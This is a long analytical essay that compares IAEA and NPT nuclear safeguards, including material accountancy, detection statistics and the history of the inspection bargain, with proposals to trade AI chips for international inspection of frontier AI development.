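Under Article III of the Statute, safeguards apply to whatever the agency itself provides. They can also apply to a deal between states if the parties ask, or to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. The Statute doesn't require members to ask, so a country could join and sit on the Board without ever being inspected.

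Under Article IX, members may make fissionable material available to the agency in whatever quantities "they deem advisable". They can keep it at home until the agency calls for it or let the agency store it in its depots. The article requires the agency to protect stored material against bad weather, theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and to spread its stocks so that no one country or region holds a large share. Contributors cannot choose which project their material goes to.

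Under Article XI, a member requesting assistance describes its project to the Board, which considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the member could obtain what it needs elsewhere, and how to share resources fairly. If the Board approves, the member must sign an agreement promising not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept the safeguards in Article XII.

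Those safeguards are strong on paper. The agency may examine a reactor's design before approving it, demand operating records and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data". It may also require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency to prevent stockpiling. If a state breaks the rules and does not correct the violation, the agency can cut off assistance and take back what it supplied. But Article XII grants these powers only "to the extent relevant" to a given project, and states have narrowed them considerably in practice. For example, states never agreed on how to run the plutonium deposits, so the agency has never used that power.

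Few countries obtained nuclear material through the IAEA. The United States had begun offering reactors and fuel directly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and had concluded about twenty cooperation agreements by the time the IAEA opened. Most buyers preferred to deal with a producer country. Uranium also turned out to be plentiful, so no agency was needed to ration it. The IAEA did act as intermediary for a few power stations, including Laguna Verde in Mexico, Karachi in Pakistan and Krško in Slovenia, and for a number of research reactors. Its reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017, is a late and modest version of the bank Eisenhower proposed. It is for countries whose normal supply fails for reasons unconnected with proliferation.

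### How the inspectors got in anyway

Most of the IAEA's early inspection work came from nuclear sales between countries. At first the United States sent its own inspectors to check what it had supplied. It later decided to hand the task to the agency, partly because other countries were beginning to export nuclear technology. If every exporter set its own inspection terms, buyers could look for the most lenient ones.

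The historian David Fischer, quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, says that every American partner except Japan at first resisted the change from American to IAEA inspectors. They knew the American inspectors and got on well with them, whereas an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. They gave way because their agreements were coming up for renewal and they still depended on American supplies. India, for instance, strongly preferred American inspectors for its Tarapur power station, but in 1963 it accepted IAEA inspectors once certain conditions were met.

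Reactors need new fuel for as long as they run, so a fuel supplier keeps its influence after the first sale. A one-time gift of technology would have given the United States much less influence over its partners.

The IAEA's safeguards rules expanded as nuclear trade grew. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to Canadian uranium for a small Japanese research reactor. Its first general rules, adopted in 1961, covered only small reactors. It extended them to large reactors in 1964, to plants that separate plutonium in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. Safeguards covered the supplied items, the nuclear material produced with them, and any building while it held such material. A state could still run a separate weapons programme with its own equipment, and inspectors had no right to look at it.

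### The NPT bargain

Ireland began pressing the UN General Assembly for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and won unanimous support in 1961. Under the treaty Ireland proposed, states with the bomb would not pass it on and other states would not acquire it. The Irish resolution did not cover civil nuclear energy or disarmament.

Countries without nuclear weapons wanted more in return. In 1965 the General Assembly called for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between them and the nuclear powers, and for a step towards disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT did not mention the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Negotiators added it late, when it became clear that many developing countries were unlikely to sign without it.

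The resulting bargain has three parts. Under Articles I and II, nuclear-weapon states may not hand over weapons or help others to make them, and non-nuclear-weapon states may not acquire them. Article IV recognises every member's right to civil nuclear technology and requires members that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

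The inspection requirement is in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was the hardest article to negotiate. Each non-nuclear-weapon state has to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it produced without outside help. The comprehensive safeguards agreements that put this into effect began in 1971, and inspectors check compliance by comparing a state's accounts with their own measurements. Article III also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material involved.

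| Arrangement | What inspectors may cover | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA project under the 1957 Statute | The assisted project | Material, equipment or services through the agency |
| Supply agreement between states, from 1959 | Supplied items and the nuclear material produced with them | A reactor or fuel from the supplier |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement, from 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Civil technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
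| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | Some or all civil facilities, as the state chooses | A stronger case for asking others to accept inspection |

Some exporters undermined this bargain for more than twenty years. A state outside the NPT could still buy reactors from them while accepting inspection only of what it bought, so joining the treaty brought less of a commercial advantage than its text suggests. Germany stopped selling on those terms in 1990, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, made comprehensive inspection a general condition of supply in 1992.

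Nearly every state eventually joined the treaty. Rosenthal and colleagues count 190 parties, with only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea outside it. Access to civil technology cannot be the whole explanation. Some governments, such as Japan and the NATO members without bombs, had less need for their own weapons because they had American protection. Others found a bomb too expensive, or wanted to be sure that their neighbours were not building one. The textbook does not rank these reasons, and an AI agreement that copies only the offer of technology may be copying the less important part.

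### Who is exempt

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only five countries can qualify. These five argued that checking whether they were secretly diverting civil material to bombs would waste inspectors' time, since they openly made bombs in dedicated plants.

Many other governments resented this. West Germany was building a large nuclear industry and feared that inspection would put its companies at a disadvantage. The United States therefore promised to open its own civil plants to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain followed. France and China, which did not join the treaty until 1992, eventually made offers too, as did the Soviet Union. To save money, the American government expected inspectors to visit mainly advanced power reactors and facilities that competed internationally.

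The five nuclear-weapon states thus accept inspection only where they choose, and the IAEA does not monitor the world's stockpiles of nuclear weapons. Vice President Joe Biden, rather than an inspector, revealed in January 2017 that the American military stockpile contained 4,018 warheads. An "IAEA for AI" that followed this example would know least about the countries with the most powerful AI systems.

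The promise of disarmament has caused lasting resentment. The United States cut its stockpile roughly sixfold between 1967 and 2009, and it argues that further cuts depend on other countries keeping their own promises. Many non-nuclear-weapon states consider these steps grudging and inadequate. In 2017 a majority of the UN's members approved a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but the states that have them did not take part. Inspectors can check at any time whether the non-nuclear states are keeping their side of the bargain, but Article VI provides no similar way to check whether the nuclear powers are negotiating in good faith.

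### India's test of 1974

The bargain failed most seriously when assistance meant for peaceful use helped a country make a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS. The United States provided the heavy water, which slows neutrons and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but nobody required it to accept inspections.

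By the late 1960s American officials suspected that India might use plutonium from CIRUS in an explosion. In 1970 they told the Indian government that this would break the terms of the heavy water contract, even if India called the device peaceful. Canada gave a similar warning. India went ahead in May 1974, described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promises.

The claim was less outlandish then than it sounds now, because the United States had also been testing whether nuclear explosions could dig harbours or release natural gas. It carried out the last of these tests in 1973. American officials could not decide afterwards whether India had broken the contract, because they were not sure that American heavy water had helped make the plutonium in the bomb. India had not violated the NPT, because it had not signed it.

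Exporters tightened their rules after the test. In 1978 the US Congress made comprehensive inspection a condition of significant nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition only in 1992. In 2008 the United States exempted India itself, which had by then openly tested nuclear weapons and still kept large nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. Many observers regretted this because it gave India access to American civil nuclear technology even though India had not accepted the treaty's main obligation.

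Inspection at CIRUS would have made a secret diversion harder, but it would not have kept people trained in civil programmes from working on weapons. Critics of Atoms for Peace point out that scientists who had studied in the United States later explored weapons work in several countries, including India and Pakistan. Researchers have since studied statistically how often assistance contributed to weapons work, which cannot be judged from one case. The lesson from CIRUS is that a supplier should define forbidden uses precisely and arrange for inspection before it delivers anything.

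### What could an AI agency offer?

The nuclear exchange worked under fairly specific conditions. A few countries had something that many others wanted and could not easily make. Buyers needed repeated deliveries, and the sellers could eventually agree on common terms. Advanced chips meet these conditions better than anything else in AI.

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the chip trade is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them, much as a reactor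 operator has to keep buying fuel. Restrictions on AI chips could be narrow, because they would cover fewer than one chip in 400,000.

Belfield acknowledges that the comparison has a weak point, because access to chips will be a much weaker incentive if better algorithms make large numbers of new chips unnecessary, or if developers learn to train a frontier model across many scattered sites. The compute needed for any given level of performance is already falling, so withholding chips may keep a country from building frontier models, but it will not permanently keep that country from building models with abilities that were dangerous when they first appeared.

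In return for inspection, a company could let a foreign hospital or university use a frontier model over the internet while keeping the weights at home. This is closer to Eisenhower's idea of a loan than selling chips is, because the supplier can end access at any time and the borrower never holds the weights. It would also avoid some of what went wrong with CIRUS, although a borrower could still misuse the model's answers. But the offer is only as valuable as the model's lead over free alternatives. Open-weight models are between three and twelve months behind, so a government might prefer a slightly worse model that nobody can switch off to a better one that requires it to accept inspection.

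Money is harder to turn into a weapon than a reactor is, though receiving it can still free up funds for a weapon. The IAEA's technical assistance is mostly small-scale help with work such as radiotherapy and crop breeding. In 2015 its fundraising target for this assistance was €69.8 million and it assisted 138 countries, or about half a million euros each. That amount is useful to a cancer clinic but would hardly persuade a government to open a secret plant to inspectors. Proposals for AI have been somewhat larger. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, its organiser, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries.

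A real share of the revenue from frontier AI could be worth far more than that, especially to states with no AI industry. But the revenue belongs to companies, as do the chips and models that a US negotiator might also offer. In the nuclear case, the American government owned the country's fissionable material until 1964 and could lease it to whomever it liked. A government today can use licensing to stop a company from exporting chips or models, but it would need new taxes or public contracts to make the company give them away or share its profits with foreigners.

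### Two plans to trade chips for inspection

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. As Hatz describes it, participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly withholding essential inputs such as advanced chips from states that stayed out. The first commitment improves on Atoms for Peace, under which recipients were asked to accept safeguards but the main suppliers were not asked to submit their own programmes to outside oversight.

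Belfield proposes a similar exchange in more detail, with two institutions that copy the relationship between the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and promote access to AI. Its mandate would closely follow Article II of the IAEA's Statute. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could start buying again.

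Belfield expects this to take years or decades and would start with existing institutions. Government institutes that test AI models would first agree on common methods, and international summits would turn these into standards. The new agency would check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Visits to data centres would come last. He points out that the IAEA did not agree its model for comprehensive inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

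Critics of an IAEA for AI say that countries do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the danger of the bomb. Belfield replies that governments already treat frontier AI as a national security matter, and that testing will supply evidence where they disagree. This reply is only partly convincing. Tests can show that a model helps people break into computer networks, but rival governments may draw opposite conclusions from that result, and one may decide to build a better model.

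The main practical advantage of the Secure Chips Agreement is that it needs only a handful of countries to start. It would put pressure on states that buy many chips but lack strong rules for frontier AI. Belfield gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples, and admits that they might resent it. Like the NPT, the agreement would create a privileged group, and it would give outsiders a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, try to soften this division with an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, under agreed norms of use and with some sharing of benefits. Excluded states might accept this more easily, but there would be more countries to monitor.

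China would be harder to bring in, and Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without it because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and American and allied concern about Chinese espionage. He defends the plan by saying that the present controls shut China out, whereas his agreement would give it a way back in. This is a fair point, but the way back is worth something to China only if the United States would really sell its best chips to a rival that had passed inspection. The Indian exception of 2008 shows that the United States can relax its export conditions for a country it wants as a partner, but it is much less clear that it would do so for a competitor.

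### Inspecting the countries in the lead

Exempting the leaders from inspection made some sense under the NPT. The treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and inspecting those that already had it would not have helped much. An AI agreement would have a different purpose. If the danger is that someone trains a model that people cannot control, or fails to protect its weights from theft, it is greatest in the data centres of the companies furthest ahead. Most of these are in the United States and China, so exempting the leaders would leave most of the riskiest sites uninspected.

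Belfield's scheme avoids this in principle, because members would have to regulate and open up their own frontier companies before they could demand the same of others. But access to chips would not induce the United States to accept inspection, because its companies and allies control the supply. Another country could offer it inspection in return, an exchange that doesn't require anyone to supply chips or lend uranium. An American government might let inspectors into American data centres if that were the only way to find out what was happening in Chinese ones, and the Chinese government might reason in the same way.

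Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a RAND study that Hatz summarises, explain why such an exchange has been slow to develop. In their account, the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading further. They consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

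The negotiating history supports this. The Soviet Union badly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and the United States did not want more nuclear powers either. This shared interest let them resolve serious technical disputes. One concerned Euratom, which already inspected its own members. Moscow dismissed this as self-inspection, while Washington did not want to damage European integration. A group of experts headed by an American and a Soviet lawyer found a formula that let states conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or with other States". Euratom kept a subordinate role, which both governments accepted.

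Even so, the NPT was an easier case than AI. The two superpowers agreed on a treaty that subjected other countries to inspections, and they gave up very little themselves. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the two leading powers directly. A shared interest like the one that produced the NPT is therefore probably necessary but may not be enough.

Inspection could also hurt AI companies commercially, even if it made their countries more secure. A firm delayed six months by an inspection dispute might lose customers to a competitor. West Germany had the same worry about its industry in the 1960s, and the United States tried to address it by offering to open its own civil nuclear plants to inspection, so that American industry would bear similar burdens. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be rules that applied equally to every frontier developer. Belfield suggests that companies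 might even welcome a single international procedure if the alternative were a dozen national ones.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Guterres has called for an international framework on AI within a year. Britain has made the most concrete proposal of any large government. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The last two items correspond roughly to the two halves of the IAEA's mandate. To turn them into a bargain, Britain would have to make a country's access to the benefits depend on its acceptance of the checks.

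The American position is the largest obstacle. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He had been more accommodating earlier that month, when Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition leaves some room for an agreement, but only if it binds both countries.

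China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and says it wants to balance development with safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) shows more of the thinking in Chinese policy circles. It is an expert report written mainly in Beijing, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign universities, and it does not commit the Chinese government. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations and praises the IAEA for combining rigorous inspections with technical assistance. It also criticises export controls, arguing that they have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Its contributors would thus like to keep offering states technical help in return for accepting inspection, but they object to the threat of withholding chips, on which O'Keefe and Belfield rely. The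 dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in September 2026 so far provides for talks about AI, but not for inspection on either side.

Grossi, the IAEA's head, opposes global control of AI, but the IAEA has never had such control over nuclear technology. The Baruch Plan was the last serious attempt to create it. Governments settled instead for the IAEA, which was weaker but which more of them had a reason to accept.

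## Counting nuclear material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA checks a state's nuclear accounts. The state declares its facilities and stocks, and inspectors check that each facility matches its declared design. Operators record everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors visit to count and sample the material, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state. These checks start from what the state has declared, so the agency needs other methods to find secret facilities.

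### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA has defined an amount that matters, called the significant quantity. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets this at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during processing, so they are larger than the amount that would end up in a bomb.

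The agency also has to notice a loss in time. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the bomb. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA set its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a sudden diversion, to roughly match these estimates. "Unirradiated" material in the table lacks the intense radioactivity of spent fuel.

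| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

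The agency may allow itself longer in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

Critics say the quantities are too high. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a highly skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. It wanted the IAEA to cut both quantities to about an eighth.

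How convincing this is depends on who is building the bomb. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium for a yield of about 20 kilotons, and the Council itself estimates that a designer with little skill would also need 6 kg. Eight kilograms, including waste, is therefore a reasonable figure for a country's first bomb of that yield, but too high for a country that has experienced designers or would settle for a smaller explosion.

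Cochran also objects that the one-month goal is longer than the time needed to make the parts. He checks the estimate of 7 to 10 days against the Hiroshima bomb, for which Los Alamos must have made the last uranium components in nine days or less. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff would have to report to the Board of Governors, which would then report to the Security Council. Prompt detection may deter a state that fears being caught, but it would leave other governments very little time to stop a state that had everything else ready.

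### Declarations and design checks

The full accounting rules apply once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover ore. They stop applying when the material has been used up or has become practically impossible to recover. A state may also ask the agency to exempt small amounts, such as the few grams in some instruments.

A state must tell the agency about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and must send more details as the design develops. It fills in a questionnaire on the building's layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, the route the material will take and how the operator will account for it. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the finished building matches the plans. They return periodically, and may do so until the facility is decommissioned.

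Inspectors need early access most at a plant that separates plutonium, because much of its pipework ends up behind thick shielding and becomes too radioactive to approach. An inspector who has not seen the pipes before then cannot easily rule out an extra one. The IAEA also uses the plant's design to decide where to take measurements. It lists the plant's essential equipment, which helps inspectors judge what the plant can do.

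As of late 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into one of its enrichment plants or shown them the design plans, according to a confidential IAEA report described in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Even if Iran later supplied accounts for the plant, inspectors would have to work out where uranium could enter and leave before they could check those accounts.

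### The operator's accounts

The operator divides its plant into material balance areas and measures all nuclear material that crosses their boundaries. A state can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the process.

Operators record plutonium in grams, batch by batch. They use a code for each type of change in the amount they hold, such as an import, a shipment to another plant, production in a reactor or loss through radioactive decay. The government sends the IAEA reports based on these records, and the IAEA compares the shipments one country reports with the receipts another reports.

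Operators normally take a complete physical inventory once a year. They then calculate how much material is missing:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

"Receipts" here includes every increase, such as new plutonium formed in a reactor, and "shipments" includes every decrease, such as measured waste. If a store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If only 518 kg are found at the end of the year, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

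A power station handles its fuel as separate, numbered assemblies, so its result should be exactly zero. Any other figure means someone has made a mistake or an item is missing. In a plant that processes powder, liquid or gas, the result is rarely zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the equipment. The figure can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

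### Counting and sampling

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, and then check the material against the records. They count and weigh items, and use radiation detectors to check many of them without opening them. They can also work out how much plutonium a sample contains from the heat it gives off. They send small samples to a laboratory for the most precise results. They test the operator's instruments by asking the operator to measure a standard that the agency supplied.

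Inspectors usually check only some of the items. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and the state has secretly emptied four of them to obtain one significant quantity. An inspector who checks 87 containers at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. If the inspector checks only 11, the chance is about 20 per cent. The IAEA called these levels "high" and "low" detection probability in 2001, and in this example the high level requires checking about eight times as many containers.

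The state could instead take 40 grams from every container. It would still have 8 kg, but each container would be only 2 per cent short, and a quick check would probably miss that. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many items and very accurate ones of a few.

A state could also falsify its records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors left. The agency coordinates some inspections across a country, which makes borrowing harder.

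### Seals and cameras

A seal shows inspectors whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from opening it. If the seal is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. At a power reactor that runs for 18 months between refuellings, for example, they can seal the core and check the fuel when the operator next opens it. They use cameras to monitor places such as storage ponds, where moving spent fuel requires heavy equipment and is difficult to hide.

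In 2025 the agency operated nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks that year. Some equipment sends its data to the agency remotely, which reduces the need for visits. The agency recently approved remote transmission for routine use at reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

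Inspectors investigate a broken or missing seal as an anomaly, but they can check seals only if they have access to them. The IAEA (2026) reported that it stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. It estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, or roughly ten significant quantities. A year later, eleven months past its one-month goal, the agency still did not know how much had survived the Israeli and American attacks or where it was. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

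### The arithmetic of a large plutonium plant

The balance formula works worst at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent when such a plant closes its balance, compared with 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 4 per cent for stores of scrap and 25 per cent for waste. Reprocessing plants handle so much plutonium that even a 1 per cent error is a large amount.

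For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year, a standard deviation of one per cent is 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the plant's result will be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three.

The agency has to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If it wants a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of honest years, it has to set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, the loss has to be another 132 kg larger:

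*smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg*

That is almost 33 significant quantities. If the state took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, barely higher than in a year when it took nothing.

Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published this argument in 1990. He calculated a figure of 246 kg for the Rokkasho plant in Japan (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). The IAEA had used the formula to set a more modest target for large plants, but dropped the target from its inspection criteria in 1991. Some people saw this as an attempt to raise standards. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests it could also have been a way to hide how poorly the method performed.

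Lyman wants the agency to demand a higher chance of detection and accept more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. At a plant of this size, accepting a false alarm in one in five years when nothing was missing would raise the chance of noticing the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) only to about 23 per cent. Better instruments would help more, but measurement error would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent before an annual balance could reliably detect that loss.

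### More frequent balances

An operator that closes its balance every month has less plutonium to account for each time. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month. If the error stays at 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 6.7 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 22 kg. That is far less than 263 kg but still nearly three significant quantities. To bring it down to 8 kg, the operator would have to close the balance about every 11 days.

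A full inventory that often would be impractical, because the operator has to stop production and empty the equipment. Large plants can instead use near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator continuously updates its records and estimates how much material is in each tank and pipe while the plant runs. These estimates also have errors, so the real improvement is smaller than in the example.

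Monthly balances also do much less to reveal a slow diversion. A state that took 8 kg over a year would remove only about 670 grams a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. Adding the twelve results does not help, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. These figures cancel out and leave the annual balance, with its uncertainty of 80 kg. Inspectors can look for a run of small losses, but an instrument that always reads slightly low produces the same pattern.

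Surveillance helps detect slow diversion because it does not depend on the size of the measurement error. Plutonium has to leave a plant through a door, a pipe or a waste container. If seals, cameras and radiation detectors cover all of these and show nothing unusual, a shortfall in the accounts is more likely to be a measurement error. But this evidence is reliable only if the design check has identified every exit. Surveillance also does not measure how much plutonium is inside. At the largest plants, the agency therefore relies partly on a judgement that nobody could have removed the material unseen.

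### Plutonium missing on paper

Lyman describes several plants that had trouble balancing their accounts of nuclear material. One plant, at Tokai in Japan, made reactor fuel from plutonium and started up in 1988. By 1994 its accounts were short by about 69 kg of plutonium, or more than eight significant quantities. The operator said that powder had stuck inside the sealed boxes in which staff handled the plutonium. It had developed an instrument to measure this powder in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, which on 69 kg is more than one significant quantity.

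The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

The nearby reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel was estimated to contain. A few months later the government said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck in the fuel's metal casings, and 29 kg had decayed into another element. That left 59 kg unexplained. The decay is plausible, since half of one form of plutonium decays in about 14 years. Lyman doubts the other figures because plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure.

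Near-real-time accountancy failed an easier test at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2001, staff from the plant's operator and from Euratom, which inspected the plant, described the system as fully operational. A pipe later leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium inside the plant, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff saw the first sign of trouble in March 2005, before the safety instruments had revealed the leak, and the operator confirmed it a month later. The operator then said its accounting system had never been meant to track material so quickly.

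Nobody had stolen the plutonium at Thorp, and there is no evidence that Japan diverted any at Tokai. But the loss at Thorp grew to almost 24 significant quantities even though nobody was trying to hide it. The statistical limits are therefore only part of the problem, because operators and inspectors also have to look at the figures promptly and act on them. Few countries have large reprocessing plants, and most of the facilities that the IAEA inspects are easier to check.

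### The yearly conclusion

The agency combines the results of its inspections with other information and publishes its conclusions in an annual Safeguards Statement. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It reached a conclusion for 175 of those states.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
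|---|---|
| All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the search for undeclared material was still under way | 61 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the state had no Additional Protocol | 31 |
| Inspected items stayed in peaceful use (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
| Inspected material in nuclear-weapon states stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as the agreements allow | 5 |
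| No conclusion | 15 |

The IAEA calls its conclusion for the first 75 states the "broader conclusion". It covers undeclared as well as declared material, and the agency can draw it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The conclusion means that the agency has found no sign of a violation, but the agency acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance.

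The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement. It does not require them to send the agency an initial report on their material, and it gives inspectors no right to check whether they have any. The agency's Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a new version, but each state has to agree to the change.

For 2025 the agency again drew broader conclusions for 75 states, and it was still evaluating another 63 with Additional Protocols. The EU (2026) cited these figures in a statement to the Board in June and noted "with grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

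The agency does this work with few people in the field. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 38 inspectors a day for more than 1,300 locations. The IAEA says funding for safeguards has not kept up with demand. In 2005 Cochran wrote that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the timeliness goals required.

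The agency has responded by concentrating on the most dangerous material. Its analysts work out how each state could obtain enough material for a bomb and estimate how long each route would take. Routes that take two years or less, or that involve separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get more inspections, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

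### The physical facts behind the method

The method works because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, measurable and slow to make. A state that diverts reactor fuel needs months to enrich the uranium or extract the plutonium, which gives inspectors time to notice.

Nuclear material is also impossible to copy. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, an accurate enough material balance will show the loss. The same calculation would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because a thief could copy them and leave the original in place.

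## Counting AI chips and training runs

Most proposals for monitoring AI would count chips instead of models, because a thief can copy a model's weights without anything going missing from an inventory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons for focusing on chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms as easily as weights, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply. A very large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Computing power is also easy to quantify, and a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

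This case applies only to large training runs. Sastry and colleagues accept that some specialised models, such as military ones, could be dangerous without needing much compute. Counting chips would do little about those models.

### From uranium to chips

Most parts of nuclear accounting have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear accounting | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Chips are not radioactive, and most of their uses are lawful |
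| Enrichment plants | Chip factories | Some steps in chip-making depend on a single company |
| Declared nuclear facilities | Data centres | An operator can quickly switch a data centre to another task |
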